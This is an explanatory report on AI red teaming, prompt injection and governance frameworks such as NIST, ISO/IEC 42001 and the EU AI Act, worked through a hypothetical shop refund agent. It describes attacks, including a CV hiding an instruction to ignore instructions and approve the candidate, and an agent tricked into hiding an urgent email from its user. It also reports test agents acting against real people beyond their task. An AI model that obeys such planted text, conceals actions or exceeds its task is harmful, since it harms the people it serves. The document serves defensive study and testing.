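# Red Teaming and Governance Frameworks in AI Security, and Their Limits Without Continuous Testing

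## How AI systems are attacked, protected and tested

AI security is the work of preventing people from misusing AI systems, stealing through them or turning them against their owners. Organisations that build or use AI spend money on it in two main ways. They pay for red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system as an adversary would to find its failures. They also align their work with a governance framework, which is a law, standard or company policy that assigns duties and decisions for managing risk and specifies what records to keep. The framework determines who must deal with the failures that red teaming finds and what record must exist afterwards.

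Red teaming began in military exercises and later spread to computer security, as *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes. AI complicates the practice. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker may not need to write any code. The model may also give different answers to the same prompt.

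### The system around the model

A model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a reply or a prediction. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and surrounding software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, for practical use.

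A hypothetical but typical online shop runs a customer-service agent. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and acts with little human oversight. The shop rents a language model from a developer and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any conversation starts. Ordinary software feeds incoming emails to the model, lets it look up customer accounts and passes its refund requests to the payment system. The agent can refund up to £100 on its own.

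Most of the danger comes from that arrangement. Without access to accounts or money, the same model could do little worse than write an embarrassing reply. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that attackers ignore the boundary between AI and other software and go for the weakest link. They add that individually safe parts can form a vulnerable system, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they surround them with the right controls. If anyone can log in to the account database, a reliable model won't protect the shop. A firm payment limit, however, restricts how much the shop can lose at a time even when the model is easily fooled. The shop can therefore learn little about its agent's security from a good test result for the model alone.

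### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. This step, called sampling, causes most of the variation that users notice in the answers. Answers still vary when operators set a value called the temperature to zero, which turns off sampling and makes the software always choose the most likely token.

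The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The calculations behind a user's answer therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

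Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect. The company sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, and in a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, describes the same trade-off, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the chips also change a model's responses. Variation is therefore mostly avoidable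 if a model developer accepts slower responses, but its ordinary customers cannot make that choice.

A model's output can vary between runs on the same input, so it could refuse a refund on one run and grant it on another. For this reason, Lempinen and colleagues argue that running a security test once is not sufficient and that testers should repeat it under the same conditions and pool the results. Attackers can also repeat an attack by sending more emails. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who tries an attack that works one time in fifty will therefore miss it 98% of the time with a single try, and about 36% of the time even with fifty tries.

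### Controls, safeguards and the attacks on them

A control is any technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a risk. A shop till that needs the manager's key for a large refund has a control on it, and there is no AI anywhere in sight. A safeguard is a control built into or around a model to stop misuse. When a model declines to write an email that impersonates a bank, the refusal its developer trained into it is the safeguard. (Usage is not uniform: Bengio and colleagues reserve "control" for the ability to steer or halt a system.)

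A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a school's tutoring chatbot explains methods but must not hand over finished homework. The attacker is a pupil who asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, and the chatbot writes the play with the answers included.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, to make the system act against its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The candidate doesn't need to log in, because the recruiter's software passes the hidden line to the model.

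Many authors call the CV case "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" alone more broadly. For instance, Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) applies the term to the story of a customer who talked a car dealer's chatbot into selling a car for $1. That story is closer to a jailbreak in the sense above, since the customer gave the chatbot the instructions directly.

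Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking in advance which part of a query is data, so that the database never runs that part as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they don't separate instructions from data. The system prompt, the customer's email and the account record all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next. Researchers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give instructions priority or by marking outside text as data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever reduce those odds to zero, and advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model has.

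It is less clear how often this happens in practice. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models, using the views of hundreds of experts and data on thousands of incidents. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) noted that relatively few recorded incidents involved it. This could be because attackers seldom try it or because victims seldom notice. Excessive agency, roughly the danger of giving a system more power to act than its job requires, ranked third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can pay out money is exposed to both risks.

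### What protects the shop's agent

The shop relies on five controls. The model's training leads it to refuse some requests, such as one for another customer's address. An input filter screens each email before the model receives it. The payment software caps the refunds the agent can issue at £100, whatever the model writes. A member of staff must approve any larger refund. The shop also logs every email, reply, account lookup and payment.

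These measures fail in different ways. Trained refusals are probabilistic, for the reasons above. A filter that looks for known phrases is also weak because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase endlessly. The cap is a fixed rule in ordinary software, the kind of limit David C recommends, and an attacker can't change it with clever wording. But it limits the size of each refund, not the number of refunds, so forty successful emails would still cost the shop £4,000. The cap also does nothing to protect the account records. Staff approval works only if staff read what they approve, and people tend to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, which Bengio and colleagues call automation bias. Logs don't stop attacks by themselves, but they may show an attacker's early, clumsy attempts while there is still time to react.

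Stacking controls in this way is common. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth", in which several layers of protection limit the damage when one fails. The benefit depends on the layers failing independently. If the filter misses one malicious email in ten and the model obeys one in ten, then one in a hundred gets through, provided that emails that pass the filter are no more likely than others to fool the model. They may be more likely to, because an attacker will look for wording that defeats both.

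David C quotes a stricter design rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to issue refunds, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't have that right either. The shop knowingly breaks this rule because it bought the agent to answer refund emails, so it has accepted some risk and has to find out how much.

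### Six ways of checking

| Method | Who does it | What it examines | What the result looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Developers or researchers, with a program that runs the tasks | Performance on a fixed set of tasks, usually by a model alone | A score that readers can compare across models |
| Penetration test | Authorised security testers | A network, application or component, for weaknesses an attacker could exploit | A list of weaknesses, with advice on repairs |
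| Red teaming | An inside or outside team acting as an adversary | Whether an attacker can reach a chosen goal | An account of the attacks that worked, sometimes with a success rate |
| Audit | Internal reviewers or an independent third party | Whether the organisation or system conforms to a standard or policy | A finding of conformity, or a list of gaps |
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers who volunteer and earn a reward for each valid report | Whatever the programme's rules leave open to them | Separate reports, arriving at no fixed time |
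| Monitoring | The operator's staff and software | The live system in real use | Alerts, logs and records of incidents |

Penetration testing and red teaming are the easiest of these to confuse. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares a penetration test to a health check that finds high blood pressure while there is time to treat it. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *penetration testing* as probing components or a whole application for exploitable vulnerabilities. Its definition of a *red team exercise* is wider. The exercise reflects real-world conditions, targets the organisation's missions or business processes, and assesses the security capability of the organisation as well as its systems. At the shop, a penetration tester might look for a flaw in the login to the account database. A red team would try to obtain a refund that isn't owed, and could use the login, a doctored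 email or an inattentive member of staff.

AI red teaming has often been narrower than that. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cybersecurity red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, while none of the cybersecurity papers did. The AI papers reported no planning before the engagement, no scanning and no exploitation of ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues want to combine the two practices. They acknowledge that others see AI as fundamentally different from other software and want separate bug bounties and reporting centres for AI flaws, because they think cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. For an agent like the shop's, the case for merging looks stronger, since its payment software and its model can fail together. Published guidance has also moved towards merging. OWASP's *GenAI Red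 Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) covers applications and agents as well as models, and its eight phases include planning, reconnaissance and mapping everything an attacker could reach.

The line between red teaming and benchmarking is also blurred. A red team may report its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve their goal. When programs generate the attempts, the result can look much like a benchmark score. In these automated tests, one model typically attacks and another judges, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that people now use "AI red teaming" for a very broad range of practices, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on its scope, structure or criteria. A buyer who hears that a product "passed red teaming"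 therefore has to ask who attacked what, with which goal and how many times.

No method in the table can replace the others. The shop could pass an audit because its paperwork is in order, even though its agent pays out to anyone who phrases the request the right way. Its monitoring could raise no alerts because nobody attacked, or because the attack looked like normal customer activity. Google therefore treats red teaming as one function among several. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) groups it with vulnerability management, threat intelligence, and detection and response, all meant to build confidence that software "continues to run securely" after its builders have finished.

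### January and December

In January the shop hired an outside red team, which spent two weeks trying to get refunds it wasn't owed and to read other people's accounts. The shop fixed the problems the team found, and the agent passed when the team tried again. The shop also follows a recognised governance framework, under which a named manager is responsible for the agent, a register lists its risks, and a committee reviews the register every year. In December an insurer asks whether the agent is secure. The shop can produce the January report and complete governance records. Together they may show that its controls were well designed, but an auditor would distinguish that from evidence that they kept working all year.

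## What red teaming contributes

The value of the shop's January report depends on how the team ran the exercise it records. The manual that OWASP published in October 2026 gives red teams a detailed template. Its eight phases, which fit the refund agent well, are planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. When the draft went out for public comment in July, NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described what testers do in each phase.

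### An exercise at the shop

Planning begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can already do. The shop chooses two attackers, a stranger with an email address and a dishonest customer with a genuine account. Both want money or other people's data. The shop leaves out employees with database passwords, so the results should not be used as evidence about insiders. The shop and the team agree that the agent, the filter, the payment software and the staff who approve large refunds are in scope, while the delivery company's website is not. They also agree on access. The team could work with only what a customer sees, which is realistic, or also read the system prompt and the code. Fuller access lets it find more in two weeks, which partly makes up for real attackers being able to take longer.

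*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) turns such choices into a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. They include whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's and how much risk the organisation will accept. The shop should answer the second question before testing starts, or it may be tempted to decide that whatever the team found is acceptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, choices about the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly influence what a red team finds.

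The plan also needs rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may not do. In 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and that by 1 October it could resume most of the work. The shop takes simpler precautions, giving its testers dummy accounts and a copy of the payment software that moves no money. The copy has to match the live software, or the results may not carry over.

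In reconnaissance, the team gathers information about the target. NeuralTrust gives the example of identifying a system's model family from the way it declines unsafe requests. In mapping, the team lists every point where an outsider can influence the agent. Incoming email is the obvious one, but the agent also reads account records, where customers can enter any text in the name and address fields. A filter that screens only emails would miss anything hidden in those fields.

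The team then attacks the agent. Because the agent's answers vary, the team sends each prompt several times and reports the risk as a probability, as Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* advises. Suppose the team sends 400 emails and obtains six refunds it has no right to, an attack success rate of 1.5%. If all six came from one wording that the team sent 20 times, an attacker who uses that wording succeeds 30% of the time. The shop needs to know both rates. The team also needs to define a successful attack before it starts. For example, it must decide whether to count a reply that promises a refund when the agent never requests one from the payment software. The shop has lost no money in that case, but a customer has the promise in writing.

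In the persistence phase, the team tests whether an attack's effects can outlast a single conversation. If the agent keeps notes on its customers, one malicious email might plant a false note that still affects its decisions a month later, even after someone has deleted the email. The team also tries to get the agent to do things it shouldn't be able to do, such as issue a refund above £100.

Impact assessment ranks successful attacks by priority. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how their company, Scale AI, does this when it tests whether models help hackers. Graders score the user's request before reading the answer, because a harmless answer makes a request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. The two scores together determine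 the severity, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). For example, if a model writes a working vulnerability scanner, the finding is medium if the user wants to check their own code and critical if the user has named a target. Graders score each conversation as a whole, since attackers split a job into pieces that look harmless separately.

Scale AI also counts it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. The shop's team should do the same and mix some honest refund requests in with the attacks, because an agent that never paid a refund would resist every attack but be no use to the shop.

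The report has to describe each successful attack closely enough for the shop's programmers to reproduce it. During remediation, the programmers could add a daily limit on the number of refunds and make the account software check that a request comes from the account's owner. NeuralTrust also describes pairing each confirmed attack with a way to detect it and adding the attack to the automatic checks that run when programmers change the software. These checks are regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether something that worked has broken. The team then retests the system. In OWASP's *AI security testing*, the organisation also calculates the risk that remains after the repairs.

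Red teaming shows the shop specific weaknesses and gives it some idea of how much work an attacker would need. It also provides material for improving the system and evidence for deciding whether to let the agent handle money.

### Specific weaknesses

A public competition shows what many red teamers working at once can find in agents. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AISI, several AI developers and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents with prompt injection. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools for tasks such as shopping or banking, 15 involved agents that wrote code, and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through its screen.

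In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and hid it from the user. In seven others, the judges checked only the action, and in the remaining two, they checked only the agent's visible reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attack makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and has no reason to look further. The shop's staff would also miss this kind of attack if they checked the agent by reading its replies.

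Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. All 13 models failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of them. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

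These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. They submitted 67,634 attacks. The overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which seems right for estimating an attacker's chances, but a vendor could quote either figure as the attack success rate.

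Participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger writing to the shop would have to guess. But they couldn't follow up on the agent's response within the same conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes, so a different group might have had more or fewer.

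Some of the weaknesses were more general than they first appeared. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a shared weakness in how models learn to follow instructions, and they call for better training and for defences in the surrounding system. The shop can't retrain a rented model, but it can add defences around it by restricting what the model can do.

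### How much work an attack takes

A success rate doesn't show how hard the attackers had to work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures this by timing how long experts posing as attackers need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

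The longer time is good news for defenders, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse. The experts beat the first system with a vulnerability that was already public but had to invent a new attack for the second, so the 10 minutes mostly measures how fast an expert can find and apply someone else's discovery. If anyone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes, unless the developer had already fixed the vulnerability.

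AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks let its experts extract forbidden information that was about as accurate as answers from a similar model with no safeguards. Safeguards were often much weaker against requests outside biological misuse, and basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard to protect because users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any extra filters.

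More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to attack. Using data from an earlier competition, AISI found that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Dziemian and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship, which was not statistically significant. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

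*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the effort in money. It reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models, all tested under the same conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the testers' attempts, though a richer or more patient attacker might do better. A price is easier for a company to use than a percentage, because the company can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. For example, an attacker would not spend $300 to trick the shop into one £100 refund, but might spend it to get forty.

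Scale AI's test shows how a model can have a low failure rate and still have safeguards that a determined expert can defeat. In September 2026 the company sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave answers that met both criteria to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts for each.

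A rate below 1% looks almost airtight, yet it is compatible with AISI's results. Scale AI sent each prompt as a single message and moved on, whereas AISI's experts kept changing their approach until something worked. The fixed set of prompts makes Scale AI's test closer to a benchmark than to an attack by a person with a goal. Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing a model as attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code, and then having experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. (Their company sells red teaming, so it has an interest in the conclusion that a simple list of prompts isn't enough, but the conclusion is sound.)

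### Material for improving systems

After the competition, the organisers gave AI developers the attacks on their own models, and gave AISI and CAISI the full data. They selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on the strongest model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. But none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

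CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this asymmetry, which can help developers choose which attacks to test with. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks that beat weak ones will get a flattering result and learn almost nothing. Attacks that beat a strong model make a better test for everybody. For the shop, this means that an attack found by other people's red teaming on a more robust model than the one it rents has a fair chance of working on the shop's model as well.

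The reruns also allow a rough comparison between model generations. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That looks like real improvement, but the attackers had no chance to tailor their attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, and the comparison doesn't show what Google changed. Old attacks become less useful as developers defend against them, so Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, followed by a three-week public bug bounty on prompt injection.

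Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018, and in January 2025 it published lessons from red teaming 100 generative AI products. It describes red teaming as the first step in identifying potential harms, which other teams then measure, manage and govern. *Comparison requires valid measurement* quotes a similar description from Anthropic, which calls red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can precede automated, quantitative tests. On this view, the red team discovers that a kind of failure exists, and others then work out how common it is.

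Microsoft's team also developed a standard way to record its findings, including the system tested, the person whose behaviour the testers imitated, and the tactics they used. That person may be a scammer or a typical user with no bad intentions. The shop could easily overlook the typical user. If an honest customer, annoyed at getting no answer, sends the same complaint three times and receives three refunds, the shop loses the same £200 it would have lost to a thief, and the programmers have the same flaw to fix.

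### Evidence for a release decision

Red teaming can help a developer decide whether to release a finished model, or a shop decide whether to let an agent pay out money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it among the techniques that can provide evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low level of risk. Finding a flaw and finding none carry different weight in that argument.

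To prove that someone can trick this agent into paying, the team needs only one repeatable way to obtain a refund it has no right to. Four hundred failed attempts don't prove that nobody can trick it, because they leave every other possible email untried, including those that a cleverer attacker would think of.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a test result as changing the odds that a system is capable of a certain harmful output under some method of attack. If the testers' procedure has probability ε of reporting a failure when there is none, a reproduced failure multiplies those odds by 1/ε. If the procedure raises a false alarm one time in 20, ε is 0.05, and even odds become 20 to 1. A clean result hardly changes the odds when the failure is rare, because the testers would probably have seen nothing either way.

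A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the question is whether the system can fail at all, but a clean result can be stronger when the question is whether failures are common. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure when the concern is a failure rate of one in a hundred. Kaur adds that the value of a clean result depends on the testers. It is most informative when the team would very probably have broken an unsafe system and very probably have failed to break a safe one. If the team would have found nothing in either case, the clean result provides no evidence, however many prompts the team sent.

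A flaw found by red teaming may not be exploitable every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. The flaw may also do less damage than it seems to. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and so never establish whether a user could act on it. Scale AI's graders partly address this by asking what the user would still have to supply, but their judgments are estimates that only an experiment with people can check. The problem is smaller at the shop, where a successful attack ends in a payment and the loss is a known sum, such as £100.

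Developers must also give testers access before a model's release if the results are to inform the release decision. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that leading AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. But in September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get access to test new models from either company. AISI has still produced results since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult practice network AISI had built for hacking tests. However, an institute can also test a model after it is public, when the results can no longer delay its release.

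### Too narrow, or only for show?

Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined the research literature and six exercises from the early years of chatbots, on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. The aims were often vague. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, leaving harder areas untested. The organisers published examples of their findings in only half of the cases, and there was no standard for what a report should contain.

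Feffer and colleagues reached a milder conclusion than their subtitle suggests. They accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, but thought that offering it as an answer to every concern regulators might have verged on theatre. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors. However, someone who reads only the words "extensively red teamed" in an announcement cannot tell whether the testing justifies that reassurance.

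Six cases from 2023 or earlier can't establish how red teams work now. The OWASP manual addresses several of the old complaints with phases for planning and reporting and a set of standard measures. But it only describes how people could work, and a company can cite it without following it. The competition is better evidence of progress because Dziemian and colleagues published its rules, scoring and number of attempts, along with reasons to be careful with the results.

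The criticism that red teaming is too narrow has held up better. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current practice tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. Microsoft accepts a version of this criticism. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* concedes that no single internal team has all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge needed for the most serious failures. The company responded in July 2026 with the External Red Team Alliance, which funds 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests. The funding is unconditional, which protects the researchers' independence but also means that they need not test any Microsoft product. One recipient, the Alignment Research Group at NYU (2026), received $25,000.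 It is too early to know whether the alliance will find flaws that Microsoft's own staff would have missed.

Another criticism is that red teamers concentrate on models and neglect everything around them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends starting before there is anything to attack, by asking whether the project needs AI at all, and continuing until the organisation retires the system. At the shop, someone involved that early could have challenged the decision to let the agent pay refunds by itself, which might have prevented more trouble than two weeks of attacks on the finished product.

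Red teamers can reply that many of them already test more than the model. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* describes work at two levels, on the model alone and on the whole application, such as Bing Chat. The Singapore Consensus calls red-teaming methods "empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities" but particularly difficult to apply where several agents interact. The complaint still applies to much of the best published evidence. AISI's jailbreak times and Scale AI's percentages concern models and their safeguards, and the competition used simulated tools and purpose-built web pages, so none of them could have revealed a mistake in the shop's payment software.

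The most damaging version of the "only for show" charge concerns what happens after the report. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that an organisation has to track the problems its red team finds, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes haven't caused new ones, and that otherwise red teaming is merely "performative". The flaws are real even if nobody acts on the report, but the shop's security depends on people outside the red team, because testers who prove that a stranger can take the shop's money can't order a programmer to prevent it.

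## How red teaming is combined with governance frameworks

Somebody at the shop must be able to give that order. Choosing that person is part of governance alignment, which means arranging an organisation's controls, tests and records to meet a chosen governance framework.

Combining red teaming with a governance framework gives test results consequences. A named owner must deal with each finding by a deadline. A threshold set before the test determines how bad a result must be to delay a release, so nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result. A record lets outsiders check later what happened. Someone also has the power to stop the release, ideally a person who gains nothing from it.

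A threshold helps most when a test is inconclusive. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon, although the tests had not shown that they would. A company with no rule for inconclusive results could have released the models without stronger safeguards.

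### One finding, from report to sign-off

Suppose the shop plans to let its agent pay refunds starting on 1 February. In December, before the red team starts, the shop sets a threshold. It must be 95% confident that no attack the team finds works on more than 1% of tries.

On 14 January the team reports that one email wording, sent from a stranger's address, won a refund on 6 of 20 tries.

The customer-service manager owns the agent's risks and enters the finding in the risk register, which lists each possible problem, how likely and costly it is, and who is dealing with it. At a 30% success rate, forty emails would bring in about £1,200 despite the payment cap. The result is far above the threshold, so the launch is on hold, and the manager has until 28 January to respond. The manager could avoid the risk by never letting the agent pay, transfer it to an insurer, or accept it, but chooses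 to reduce it. The programmers change the account software to release a refund only after the customer confirms the request while logged in, and they add a daily limit on refunds.

The threshold then tells the team how long the retest has to be. If the team resends the wording 20 times and gets nothing, the fix has clearly done something, because an agent that still failed 30% of the time would survive 20 tries with a probability of only 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. But an agent that failed 1% of the time would survive 20 tries 82% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the team needs a number of clean tries *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05, and the smallest such number is 299. The team sends 300 emails from strangers' addresses, in the original wording and close variations, and gets no refunds. (The calculation covers only emails like these.)

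The team also repeats the attack from a genuine customer account, because its plan included a dishonest customer. This time 3 of 300 tries succeed, which doesn't meet the threshold. The login check can prove who is asking for the money, but not that a parcel never arrived.

The decision now goes to the finance director, who doesn't run the agent project and can refuse to launch it. The director lets the agent go live on 1 February with an extra rule in the payment software that limits each account to one automatic refund a year. Staff handle the rest. A dishonest customer can still steal £100, or more by opening more accounts. The director accepts that risk in writing until 30 June, when the exception lapses and somebody has to review it again. The register now contains the finding, the fix, both retest results and the director's signature.

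Exceptions are also the easiest way to defeat the arrangement. If the director signs one for every finding, the threshold stops nothing, even though the register still looks complete.

### Two voluntary standards

The shop's procedure broadly follows the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that NIST published in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers responsibilities, policies and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. *Map* means describing the system, its setting and the people it could harm. *Measure* means testing the system and tracking its risks, and *manage* means ranking those risks and deciding what to do about them. At the shop, the red team's threat model was part of mapping and its attacks were part of measuring. The register entry and the fix were part of managing, and the rule that the finance director had to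 sign off on the launch was part of governing.

Much of this work comes before release, including the decision whether to proceed, but NIST also expects organisations to monitor a system in use and to have a way of switching it off if it doesn't behave as intended. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which describes 12 risks and suggests actions against each. These actions include red teaming systems for weaknesses such as prompt injection and checking regularly that security measures still work.

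NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The shop chose 1%, but it could have chosen 20% and followed the framework just as closely. A supplier's statement that it is "aligned with NIST" therefore means little until the buyer knows which threshold the supplier chose and whether its system met it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets formal requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assess its risks, plan how to treat them and get management's approval for any remaining risk. It must also audit itself, hold management reviews and correct any failure to meet the requirements. An annex lists controls, including testing before release and monitoring in operation, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

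Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 allows an outside body to certify an organisation's management system. If the shop were certified, the insurer would know that the shop has a process for handling a finding like the one in January, but not how often the agent pays out by mistake.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and its duties depend on the kind of AI. One set applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the Act has required developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which is effectively red teaming.

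Under Recital 114 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", using internal or independent external testers as appropriate. They should also "continuously assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The recital doesn't call for repeated adversarial testing at any set interval, so a developer could try to meet the continuing duty mostly with policies and monitoring.

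A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety and security chapter agree to decide in advance which levels of systemic risk they will accept. They also agree to evaluate models before release, use independent external evaluators unless an exemption applies, and monitor models and report serious incidents after release.

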